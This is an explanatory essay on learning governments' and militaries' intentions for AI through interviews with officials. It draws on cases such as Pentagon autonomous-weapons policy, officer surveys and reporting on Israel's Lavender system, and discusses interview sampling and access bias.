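# Learning what governments and militaries intend with AI by interviewing officials

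## What does it mean for a state to intend something with AI?

Interviewing officials is one way to find out what states plan to do with artificial intelligence (AI). Researchers talk to current and former officials who make or carry out policy, such as ministers, defense officials, military officers and diplomats. They ask what the officials' government wants from the technology, what it has decided and what it would refuse to do. Scholars have studied other secretive matters this way, such as nuclear weapons. Forecasters use the answers to estimate how AI will change wars and rivalries, and governments use them when deciding what to build, what to ban and whom to trust.

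Interviewers try to learn, among other things, whether a military will let weapons choose human targets without a person's approval. A forecaster who expects a person to approve every strike will predict slower wars, with more chances to stop, than one who does not. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, argues in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that if AI takes people out of the decision, killing gets easier, and so does going to war. Beliefs about rivals also matter. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the United States must start experimenting with autonomy now, largely because Russia is already learning from its own systems in Ukraine. Much of that urgency depends on this reading of Russia being right.

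The American answer is hard to find, although the Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Weapons that an operator can watch and stop fall between the two. All of them must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

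That phrase does not require a person to approve each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a commander who assesses the surroundings and decides to launch the weapon has exercised judgment, and the weapon can then act alone. American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the wording was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment changes with the setting. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) interprets the directive as not currently authorizing any offensive, fully autonomous weapons and knows of no report that the military has deployed any. But Tan points out that the Pentagon has never directly said so.

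### Goals, plans, ambitions and practice

For a forecaster, a state's intention is what its decision makers plan to do and under which conditions. In ordinary talk, the word can mean a leader's goal or an approved plan, such as a signed directive or doctrine. It can also mean an agency's ambition to build something, for which it seeks money and permission, or what operators do in practice with the systems they have. These can conflict within one government, as they did in the United States in 2026.

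Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted speed, and in January he told the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that he also ordered the department to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. That spring he assured senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions," according to Lyngaas's CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*. The two positions are compatible, but the second describes only current practice and leaves open what Hegseth would like the practice to be in 2028.

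Meanwhile the approved plans were changing. In April the Pentagon adopted a new targeting doctrine without publishing it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, which draws on internal documents. Under the older procedure a human operator starts every action, but under the new doctrine AI systems would start some steps while a person supervises. An official told Bloomberg that the tools do not select or strike targets on their own. In June President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days.

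The agencies' ambitions were larger than anything in the signed documents. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon office, was set up late in 2025 with $225 million. Its budget request for fiscal year 2027 was roughly $54 billion, about 240 times as much. Then in September Hegseth announced a new military command for autonomous warfare. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo in which the two officials in charge of the project set October 1, 2027 as the date for initial operations. Creating such a command takes an act of Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if no legislation comes.

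In practice, American forces were already using AI in the war with Iran to sift data and flag possible targets. General Michael Kurilla, who ran the 2025 bombing campaign against Iran and has since retired, said his command built a system that could handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds, and that his successor was using it. People may well have approved every target, but neither the directive nor Hegseth's assurance establishes how much thought went into each approval.

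These layers contradicted each other in places. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Hegseth's January memo apparently dropped the requirement of appropriate human judgment. Yet Lyngaas found that the 2023 directive, which contains that requirement, was still in effect months later. A Pentagon official told CNN that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop," but the Congressional Research Service reads the directive as not requiring a human in the loop. An interviewer who asked a minister's aide, a lawyer, a program manager and a targeting officer the opening question could get four honest but different answers.

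### Intention, capability and prediction

Capability is what a state can do with the systems, people and money it has, and it can easily differ from what the state intends. A weapon that can pick its own targets may still wait for an operator only because policy requires it, and an official could change that policy overnight with a signature. A state may also want something it can't yet do. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, refused to let the Pentagon use his company's models in fully autonomous weapons because, he said, the best current systems were "simply not reliable enough." He allowed that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defense.

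The chance that a state does something with AI depends on how likely its decision makers are to intend it, how likely they are to succeed if they do, and how likely it is to happen anyway if they don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 60% chance that a state intends to field weapons that choose human targets by 2030, a 50% chance that it succeeds if it does, and a 10% chance that its units end up using such weapons without any decision if it doesn't. The forecast is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. An interview that revealed the state's intention with certainty would raise the forecast only to 50% if the state intended to field the weapons, and lower it only to 10% if it did not.

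Failure and drift both happen in practice. Russia spent some twenty years on a plan to link its forces in one command network and has, according to CSIS, effectively shelved it in favor of simpler tools that frontline units asked for. Ukraine's battle-management software, Delta, began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in Donbas, and it grew one application at a time into the system that connects hundreds of types of drone. Someone who interviewed senior Ukrainian officials in 2016 about their plans for military software would probably have heard little about Delta.

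Tan gives an example of how the use of weapons could drift the same way. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of enemy tanks that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives. The directive is unclear about how tightly an operator must define a group of targets, so it is also unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. If commanders got used to allowing this, the swarm would be choosing targets to a degree that no leader had approved.

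### Why AI makes intentions hard to read

AI is a general-purpose technology, so the fact that a state has it is weak evidence of what the state intends to do with it. A state that licenses a language model might plan to automate paperwork or targeting. Anthropic has said that the Pentagon and other agencies use its model Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, but the Pentagon has not publicly set out the full range of uses.

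Private firms also build much of the AI that states use, and they have intentions of their own. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts of up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. When it later asked for the right to use the models for "all lawful purposes," Anthropic refused to allow two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk.

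The Pentagon may have punished Anthropic because officials did not want any company to hold a veto over military operations. This is a weaker claim than that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons badly enough to punish a supplier over them, and the record supports it at least as well. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dispute began when Anthropic asked how the military was using Claude, and officials feared that the company might try to limit them. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the department had put Claude, or any other frontier model, inside an autonomous weapon.

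A state's plans for AI can also change quickly. About ten years passed between the first version of Directive 3000.09 and the 2023 revision, and the Pentagon must now review it every year. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology is outdated six months after it is written. In April 2026 Hegseth promised Congress a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare, which would sit beneath an existing command. By the end of September he was proposing a full command with some of the powers of a military service, so even a careful interview from May would have been out of date by October.

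Many officials have not made up their minds. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the military was still developing procedures for different levels of autonomy, depending on risk, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*. Congress had not settled the matter either. The Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill spelled out what human supervision of a weapon must include, while the House committee's draft left more of that to the Pentagon. An official interviewed before the government has decided may offer a personal guess, which someone reading the transcript could mistake for policy.

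### Where the evidence comes from

Researchers have several kinds of evidence, and each is better suited to some of the four meanings of intention than to others. Speeches and doctrine show what leaders want others to hear and what a military has officially adopted or is debating. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers connected with China's armed forces, along with officers' public statements, and concluded that these forces intend to use AI to strengthen their "kill chains," the steps that lead from finding a target to attacking it. Such statements can be weak evidence, though, because a dishonest government may be able to give the same speech as an honest one.

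Spending is harder to fake, and economists would call a large outlay a costly signal. A budget shows which ambitions have won support, as long as one distinguishes what an executive requests from what a legislature grants. The $54 billion above was a request. Whether funding lasts matters as well as how large it is. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, made Palantir's targeting software, Maven, a "program of record," a status that brings stable funding, according to a memo reported in Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Procurement notices, in which a government body describes something it wants and invites suppliers to bid, add technical detail, often before the system exists.

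Track II dialogues are unofficial meetings of experts and former officials from rival states. They can reveal worries and misunderstandings that diplomats would not raise in a formal negotiation, but the participants cannot commit their governments to anything.

Observed use is the best evidence of practice, but only if observers agree on what they saw. CSIS, for example, says in one passage that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the drone itself, and in another that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

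Interviews can reveal what none of these record, especially the arguments inside a government before it decided and the conditions under which it would change course. An elite interview is a research interview with someone chosen for influence or inside knowledge. *Elite Interviewing in Political Science* (2026) defines elites broadly as people who hold or have held a privileged position, and so have probably had more influence on political outcomes than the general public. By that definition, a retired colonel can count as well as a minister. The same study found that 145 of 14,750 articles in 13 leading journals between 2000 and 2023, about 1%, were built on such interviews. Most of these also used other evidence.

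Before an interview starts, the researcher and the official agree on how the researcher may use what the official says. On the record means the researcher may publish the words with the speaker's name. On background usually means the researcher may publish the content but identify the speaker only by an agreed description, such as "a senior defense official." Off the record means the researcher may not publish the content, although it can still guide later questions. Usage varies, so a careful researcher spells out what each term allows.

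Officials sometimes say more under their own names than they do anonymously. In February 2024 Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said publicly of always having a human in the loop for every autonomous decision, "I don't think that's possible ..." (The Washington Times, 2024). In 2026 an unnamed official gave CNN a more reassuring account, saying that a human had always been in the loop. Around the same time, an unnamed official told NOTUS the same thing in nearly identical words, so counting the two as separate sources would count one press statement twice.

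## What have officials and officers told researchers about military AI?

Most of the people researchers have asked about military AI are mid-ranking officers in countries whose armed forces give academics access. These officers know how soldiers treat new software and what would make soldiers trust it, but few decide what their government will build or allow.

### Australian officers on AI in command

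The most detailed account comes from Australia. For *Evolving towards military innovation*, Neads, Farrell and Galbreath (2023) interviewed 17 serving Army officers and one civilian defense official between August and November 2020 about AI in command and control, the work of planning operations and directing units. They chose people from varied roles to hear a range of professional opinion. Most were lieutenant colonels, identified only by rank and branch, but two major generals and a brigadier spoke under their own names. The Army's own research center partly funded the study.

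The Army had already published a strategy for robots and autonomous systems in 2018. The government projected AU$55 billion of investment in new land systems, including enough drones and robotic ground vehicles to equip a brigade. The Army expected AI to help its commanders decide faster than an enemy could.

The officers mostly accepted the plan's reasoning, which began with China's rise, but disagreed about how soon that threat would reach Australia. They liked the idea that machines could spare soldiers' lives and give a battlegroup the combat power of a brigade. Some suspected that the plan's real purpose was to employ fewer people.

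They were more divided about using AI in command. Several wanted software to analyze terrain, or to play the enemy when a staff tests its plan, which one officer called the Army's "biggest weakness in planning." Others asked how they could trust a tool whose algorithms they did not understand. One said, "Commanders are not comfortable if the decision-making process is not theirs," and thought they would like it even less if a machine made the decision.

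Enthusiasts and skeptics both drew on their experience with the Army's existing software. Under the LAND 200 program, the Army had been giving its units digital radios and a battle management system, a shared electronic map of where friendly forces are. Many units had too little bandwidth, so the positions on the map lagged, sometimes badly enough to mislead. Some officers ignored the system or switched it off. One recalled a major exercise in 2017 in which the commander ordered the headquarters to use the system, but the staff could not make it work, so they used it to brief the commander and did their actual work without it.

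Skeptics expected similar problems with AI. Enthusiasts blamed muddled purchasing and timid institutional thinking. Both camps complained that digital systems had enlarged the headquarters and tempted senior officers to micromanage. Some enthusiasts hoped AI would make junior units capable enough that commanders would leave them alone. Neads and colleagues concluded that the Army was settling on gradual change that builds on what it already has. One example is a Microsoft contract for a tool that transcribes spoken radio messages.

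For a forecaster, the study is mainly evidence about what armies do in practice and how likely they are to succeed at what they intend. An analyst who read only the strategy and the projected spending would probably predict fast adoption. The account of the 2017 exercise is a reason to expect slower adoption. Official records tend to miss this sort of fact, since the commander would presumably have reported that the headquarters used the system. But 2020 was before language models came into general use and before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and officers who have watched both may well have changed their minds.

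### Britain, Finland and Estonia

For the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Won't Replace the General* (2025), researchers interviewed defense practitioners, legal experts and people leading the adoption of AI about its use in British battlefield command. The main issues were the limits of the technology, who would be legally responsible for a decision, the role of private companies, and how war changes when frontline AI turns so much of it into data. The researchers doubt that adoption will be steady and predictable, and they expect it to change command posts, operating concepts and how officers see their profession. This is a bigger change than Neads and colleagues foresaw. The difference may be due to the five years of events between the studies, or to interviewing lawyers and adoption leaders as well as soldiers, but two studies are not enough to tell. The British interviews are relevant to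 understanding why units may not carry out a plan as approved.

The Finnish evidence comes from a survey, which produced numbers but did not allow follow-up questions. For *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Turunen and Keinonen asked students on the General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 to rate their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale. The students had typically served ten to fifteen years. Of those invited, 134 (69%) answered, and about two thirds of the respondents also wrote comments.

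The officers strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as people stayed involved. In response to the statement that advanced AI could run a precisely limited operation on its own, including giving orders to soldiers, many said that a human must always answer for the use of lethal force. One suggestion was that AI might command other machines but not people.

Opinion changed between the two rounds. In autumn 2025, most of the responses to the statement that armies should limit AI to routine data collection and monitoring favored using AI as widely as possible. Officers argued that limits would give the advantage to an adversary that did not limit its own use.

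The survey is hard to use as a forecast for two reasons. The researchers told the officers to assume that there was no legal obstacle and that other NATO members had approved something similar. A government would have to settle those questions, so the answers show what officers would accept once others had decided. The condition about human involvement is also ambiguous. Turunen and Keinonen describe it as a human on the loop, who supervises a machine that can act by itself, but many of the comments describe a human in the loop, who makes the final decision, which would be a different policy for a weapon.

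*Military AI and autonomous weapon systems* (Pekarev, 2024) draws on six focus groups with 53 citizens and on in-depth interviews with military experts about unmanned ground vehicles, all conducted in Estonia in 2021. The interviews grew out of a European Commission project on such vehicles, and researchers from the Estonian Military Academy helped gather the data. Pekarev had served as a commander, staff officer and legal adviser, which probably helped with access and may have influenced the choice of worries to ask about.

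The questions covered how autonomous systems would change fighting, who would be responsible if one committed a war crime, and why people might distrust an algorithm's reasoning. Pekarev found that citizens and experts were similarly uncertain about unmanned warfare. By 2024, Pekarev writes, people saw AI-powered drones as part of conventional war, so the same experts might answer differently today. The interviews are much better evidence of how soldiers would receive unmanned vehicles than of whether Estonia plans to arm them.

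### What an experiment adds to an interview

Interviewees tend to say that accuracy, the law, human control and the safety of their own troops all matter. An experiment can estimate how much each matters. In October 2023, Lushenko ran such an experiment with senior officers studying at the US Army and Naval War Colleges (*AI, trust, and the war room*, 2026). Most were between 36 and 55 years old, and the American military will draw its generals and admirals from this group.

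The design is a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate descriptions whose features vary at random. Each officer read about a large war in which the US Army adopts a new AI-enabled technology against an equally strong enemy. A computer then filled in nine features:

- whether the technology works on the ground, in the air or in space
- what it is for, such as strikes, protection or collecting intelligence
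- how precise it is
- how much it does without a human
- how many civilians die
- how many friendly troops it saves
- how much it contributes to the mission
- whether no rules, national rules or international rules govern it
- which other country has it

The officer rated trust in the technology from one to five, then did the same for eight more random combinations. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

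The other eight features were set at random, so descriptions with maximum precision and those with moderate precision were alike on average in everything else. Apart from sampling error, any gap between their average trust ratings must therefore come from precision. The average was 0.70 for maximum precision and 0.59 for moderate precision. The difference of 0.11, a little under half a point on the original five-point scale, is the average marginal component effect, which is the change in average trust when one feature switches and the rest vary as before.

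The AI's purpose mattered less. Officers trusted AI for intelligence collection about 0.07 more than AI for strikes, and AI for protection about 0.05 more, though the evidence for the protection figure is weaker. Trust in AI for strikes still averaged about 0.61, on the trusting side of the midpoint. Some human control raised trust, and so did international regulation. Lushenko also showed officers the same description before and after the nine ratings, and 87% of the answers matched.

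An interviewer could hardly learn whether an officer would give up precision or human control first, because the officer can say that both are essential. Rating whole packages also makes it easier for officers to be frank, since nobody has to say aloud that civilian deaths matter less than the mission.

Finnish officers in 2025 wanted few limits on AI because adversaries would accept none. The considerations that Lushenko found to shape trust do not include adoption by an adversary. The two results are compatible, because an officer can distrust a system and still want it when the enemy has one. Trust ratings could therefore be a very poor forecast of adoption.

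The experiment also has limits. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about the strategic decisions leaders make in a war room, but officers rated a technology with features such as precision and civilian deaths, which sounds a lot like a weapon. Random assignment also produced some odd combinations, such as a communications relay that kills civilians. And an experiment can only vary features its designer thought of, so varying these nine could not have uncovered a headquarters that pretended to use its software.

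The same approach can study behavior more directly. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment comparing how cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and members of the public rely on AI when identifying targets.

### Israeli officers on how they used Lavender

Australian, Finnish and American officers told researchers what they thought of AI, while six Israeli intelligence officers told a journalist how they had used it. Abraham (2024) published their accounts in *‘Lavender’*, an article in the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its partner Local Call. All six had served in the war in Gaza that followed the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, and had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets. Abraham does not name them.

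According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter in Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It had learned the features of known members and looked for them in surveillance data on most of the territory's 2.3 million people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its choices by hand and found that 90% had ties to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt Lavender's lists wholesale. Before a strike on a suspected junior fighter's home, they said, the only check on Lavender's choice was whether the target was a man.

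Some of these claims come from more officers than others. Four officers said that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people. Two said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior target. The much-quoted figure of 20 seconds per check came from one officer, whom Abraham calls B, describing his own routine. At that speed, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks.

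If one name in ten was wrong, the list included about 3,700 people by mistake. The real number may have been higher. B. said officers lowered the qualifying score on days without enough targets. When the army broadened its definition of a Hamas operative, the machine began to flag police officers and civil defense workers.

Some of the officers defended the system. B. said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The accounts are more believable because defenders and critics described much the same procedure, and because one officer admitted to approving strikes on hundreds of homes, many of which killed civilians. But all six had agreed to talk to a magazine that opposed how Israel was fighting the war, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts.

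The Israeli military (IDF) rejected their account, telling the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The army had good reason to contest the story. Within weeks, critics were calling Lavender a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", according to *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris.

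Much of the reply concerns rules rather than the practice the officers had described. An officer could spend 20 seconds on a target even under a directive that analysts must check every one. The reply gives no figure for how long checks took or how many people were in the database.

The officers and the army do contradict each other on prediction, and an Israeli officer had already described a predictive tool. In a private lecture at Tel Aviv University in 2023, the commander of the data science and AI center in Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, described a machine that ranked people by their resemblance to known militants. He said the army had used it in 2021. +972 Magazine obtained footage of the lecture. The machine may have been a forerunner of Lavender, since the six officers said the army had developed Lavender for the war that began in October 2023. But the army later said it had no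 system that did what the commander described.

The commander also assured his audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions." He would probably have told an interviewer the same in 2023, and he may have meant it. According to the officers, this stopped being true for junior targets about two weeks into the war. The army's plan had apparently depended on there being few enough targets for people to examine, a condition nobody had stated.

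In September 2024 Human Rights Watch found that four digital tools the Israeli army was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published in mid-2024 by the London defense think tank RUSI, argues that the army had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. Its author had earlier assumed that Gospel, a system that marks buildings, had a more limited role in targeting, but found many of those assumptions harder to maintain after the reports on Lavender. The author also warned that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems.

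That warning also applies to later work. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discuss an analysis which finds that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. That finding is only as reliable as the available descriptions of how the system works. The London Review of Books quoted B.'s remark about the statistical mechanism, but this adds no new evidence because the remark still comes from one officer.

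The newest reporting covers more senior figures. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI helped Israel carry out mass bombardment while making it look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The investigation includes a reported exchange from two days into the war, which Anadolu Agency's *İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze Şeridi'ndeki kitlesel yıkımını sistematik hale getirdi* (2026) summarizes in Turkish. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, told the cabinet that the army had hit 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. Halevi answered that these were the approved targets. Netanyahu then said he did not care about targets and told Halevi to flatten buildings. If the account is accurate, it is evidence of a leader's goal that six intelligence officers could not have supplied.

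AI's contribution is less clear from the numbers in the same summary. The army hit 1,500 targets in two days, or 750 a day. By the 35th day it had announced 15,000, so the average had dropped to about 430 a day, still almost three times the pace of the 51-day war of 2014. Perhaps AI kept a campaign going that would otherwise have run short of approved targets. That would fit B.'s memory that officers finished their targets quickly while superiors shouted for more.

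### Whose plans are missing

Researchers have by now covered colonels, staff college students and cadets in open societies fairly well, but their studies hardly include ministers, ministry officials, procurement staff or legislators. The Australian study included one civilian, and the British one included people who lead the adoption of AI. The gap is partly practical, because researchers can reach a whole class of respondents at once at a war college but not in a cabinet.

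Senior officials and officers usually talk about military AI at public events. On September 8, 2025, for example, Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI took evidence on the subject. According to Big Innovation Centre's *AI in Military and Defence* (2026), the speakers included Dariusz Standerski, a secretary of state in Poland's digital ministry, along with a British colonel and the deputy head of strategy and plans at UK Strategic Command. They spoke under their own names, before an audience. Officials in that position can explain existing policy but are unlikely to describe debates the government has not yet settled.

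The most specific plan from a senior decision maker came from a speech rather than an interview study. Richard Knighton, the chief of the UK defense staff, announced a Rapid AI Delivery Task Force at London Tech Week. According to City AM's *UK defence chief*, it will report directly to him and be able to bypass the usual rules for buying and hiring. Its priorities are combining intelligence, electronic warfare, automated military planning and drone swarms that use AI. But a speech gives researchers no chance to ask what a planning tool may decide by itself, or what would make Knighton stop it.

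Research on mid-level officers might still anticipate such plans, since some of them will one day run their armed forces, but the lag is long. In the speech, which the UK Ministry of Defence published, Knighton recalled two Army officers telling a room of 350 people at Staff College in 2003 that they preferred paper notebooks to digital ones. A researcher who had surveyed that room would have learned what its officers thought of computers, but probably very little about the task force that one of them would later set up.

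## How are officials chosen and questioned, and who is left out?

To learn what a government will do with AI, a researcher has to start from a decision and identify the people who made it or will make it, rather than rely on the many colonels available through war colleges. In June 2026, for example, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Someone studying how the Pentagon arrived at the new wording would begin by listing everyone who could know, including the policy staff who drafted the text, the lawyers who reviewed it, the commanders who wanted more freedom, the officials planning the autonomous warfare command, and the congressional aides who were writing rules of their own.

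The interview list should also include lower-ranking officials. A deputy secretary may have spent twenty minutes on the directive, while a civilian three grades below worked on it daily, remembers who objected, and has had less practice at giving a polished account. The list should also include contractors and think-tank analysts, who have less to protect but mostly know the arguments secondhand.

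### Choosing people who know

Choosing names from this list at random is a poor way to study a decision, because it can miss the people who were involved. If the list has 200 names and five of those people attended the meetings that settled the wording, a random sample of 20 would miss all five about 59% of the time. *Process Tracing and Elite Interviewing* (Tansey, 2007) argues for non-random sampling in process tracing, which means explaining an outcome by finding evidence for each step that led to it. Random sampling is useful for estimating what the average official thinks, but that isn't the researcher's aim here.

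*Aligning Interviewing with Process Tracing* (Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo, 2024) builds on this argument and suggests how to judge who is relevant. The best interviewees took part directly in the events. People who heard about the events first-hand from participants, or watched from close by, are also useful, and people closer in time to the events are usually better. But participants have more reason to hide things, so someone close to the events who didn't take part may be easier to reach and franker.

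An official's job title can mislead interviewers about what they know. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, was a poorer source on why Moscow put missiles in Cuba than his post suggests. The scholar Mark Kramer pointed out in 1990 that Dobrynin took no part in the highest-level deliberations and learned of the missiles only after the Americans had found them. An ambassador today could be just as ignorant of a secret AI program and sincerely deny that it existed.

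The most useful person to interview may also be someone a researcher wouldn't think of. Michael's clash with Anthropic was over contract terms, so a contracting officer who wrote the clause on permitted uses might know more about the Pentagon's plans for Claude than a general who uses it.

Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo recommend following the order of events when scheduling interviews, because researchers learn from each conversation whom to see next and what to ask. They cite Oliver Kaplan's research on Colombian villages that organized to protect themselves during the civil war. Kaplan interviewed villagers before former fighters, whom he considered less reliable, so he knew which protective campaigns to ask the fighters about and could spot gaps in their answers.

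There is no correct number of interviews. In 2021 the journal *Gender & Society* said it would closely scrutinize papers based only on interviews with fewer than 35 people. Gonzalez-Ocantos and Masullo think this is the wrong test for process tracing, where one statement can be stronger evidence than dozens of others. In Chile, for example, the opposition had enough votes to block a tax reform in 2005 but let it pass. An opposition deputy told the researcher Tasha Fairfield that they had done so reluctantly, to avoid hurting their presidential candidates with voters who cared about equity. The deputy would have been unlikely to say this if the government's appeals to equity had made no difference.

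A common rule is to stop when new interviews only repeat old ones. This works if the interviewees are independent of each other. The two unnamed officials who gave CNN and NOTUS the same line probably were not. It's safer to stop when people with different jobs and interests start repeating each other.

Researchers sometimes need a representative sample. Lushenko wanted to know how much American officers trust different kinds of AI on average, and a few well-informed officers could not have answered that. Predicting whether units will use a new system also requires a representative sample, since that depends on thousands of people. If no list exists to draw from at random, the researcher can divide the group into types, such as pilots, lawyers and intelligence analysts, and interview a set number of each. This guards against missing a whole type, but it doesn't produce reliable percentages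 for the whole group.

### Getting in and agreeing terms

Even well-connected researchers have people decline or cancel interviews. Menzies's *Elite Interviewing as an In-Betweener* describes 22 interviews about education policy in England with former ministers, civil servants, advisers and think-tank staff. Menzies had led a think tank and already knew many of them. One former secretary of state said they would be "delighted" to take part, then returned to government and cancelled. Another person pointed to their published diaries and said they had received too many such requests. Someone Menzies had known for years consulted a more experienced colleague and declined, fearing that an interview might break the Official Secrets Act, even though the subject was education.

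Gatekeepers such as private secretaries and press officers tend to respond to introductions. The usual advice is to start with less important people and work upward. Menzies did the opposite, recruiting a few senior people first so that their names would show others that taking part was worthwhile. This approach only works for researchers who already know someone senior.

The interviewer and the official then agree on terms. In the consent form, Menzies promised not to link comments publicly to names, but let interviewees choose to be listed as participants. Most did, and one former minister was glad to have their legacy acknowledged. Menzies also often checked quotations with the speakers before using them. One speaker thanked Menzies for this, and another asked to be named with the quotation.

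Letting officials check their interview material can make them more willing to talk, but it also gives them a veto. Widner, in *Descriptive Accuracy in Interview-Based Case Studies*, notes that journalists reject the practice because it lets sources act as censors. A reasonable compromise is to let officials correct facts and context but not withdraw statements they regret. The researcher has to explain these terms before the interview.

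### How access distorts the sample

Access bias is the distortion that arises when the people a researcher interviews differ from those who can't be reached or decline to talk. It can happen even if everyone interviewed tells the truth.

Press offices are one reason some officials are left out. A serving officer usually needs permission to speak, and a researcher who applies through the press office will meet someone the office trusts to explain the policy. That person may be honest and well informed, but the researcher won't hear from a colleague who thinks the policy is failing.

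Retired officials are easier to reach because they have time and no longer need permission, but they forget details. Widner cites research from the 1980s by Norman Bradburn and others, according to which people can't recall about 20% of critical details after one year and 60% after five. Retired officials also know the government as it was when they left. This matters more than usual for AI policy, because an official who retired in 2021 never had to decide what a ministry should do with modern language models.

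Foreign researchers often depend on officials who speak English. These officials are more likely to have studied abroad, to attend international conferences and to deal with foreigners in their jobs. They may also care more about foreign opinion than their colleagues who buy weapons.

Reform-minded officials also tend to agree to interviews. Widner's program at Princeton, Innovations for Successful Societies, asks public servants to help their counterparts in other countries learn from their experience. This request is good for getting specific answers, but it probably appeals most to people who are proud of what they did. The program also interviews critics, which helps offset this bias.

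Snowball recruitment, in which each interviewee names the next, can make these problems worse. Suppose a ministry is evenly split between skeptics and enthusiasts, and each interviewee names someone from their own camp 80% of the time. If the first interviewee is a skeptic, then on average about 73% of the first five will be skeptics. The effect fades as the chain gets longer, but many studies of officials use a few short chains. Starting several chains in different offices is a simple remedy.

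Finally, researchers want to be invited back, and this affects whom they meet, what they ask and what they publish. A researcher whose next project depends on a ministry may leave out a question that would annoy its officials. Menzies admits that people who are half inside a policy world can be especially tempted to seem on the interviewee's side, because their standing is less secure than that of insiders.

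These causes don't all bias accounts in the same way. The six Israeli officers who described Lavender chose to speak to a magazine opposed to the war, so their accounts may be biased in the opposite direction from a press office's.

Interviews can greatly understate how common a view is when the officials who hold it are less willing to talk. Suppose 100 officials work on autonomous weapons and 30 of them favor full autonomy. Official policy promises human control, so supporters of full autonomy are wary, and only 10% of them agree to an interview, compared with 30% of the other 70. The researcher interviews 3 supporters and 21 others. In this sample, 12.5% of officials favor full autonomy, compared with 30% of the whole group.

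A larger study would not fix this. With 1,000 officials and the same rates, the researcher would interview 30 supporters and 210 others and get 12.5% again. The smaller margin of error could make the estimate look more reliable than it is.

The true odds of support are 30 to 70, or 3 to 7. Supporters are a third as likely to talk, so the odds in the sample are a third as large, 1 to 7, or 12.5% support. A researcher who knew how much less willing supporters were to talk could reverse the calculation to find the true level of support. The table shows the results for a sample with 12.5% support.

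| Supporters' willingness to talk, compared with others | True support |
|---|---|
| Twice as high | 7% |
| The same | 12.5% |
| Half as high | 22% |
| A third as high | 30% |
| A fifth as high | 42% |

Researchers rarely know this ratio. Without it, they can be certain only that 3 officials support full autonomy, 21 don't and 76 didn't answer, so the true level of support is between 3% and 79%. A high response rate narrows the range. In the Finnish survey, 69% of the invited officers answered. If 80% of those had backed some policy (an invented figure), support among everyone invited would be between 55% and 86%.

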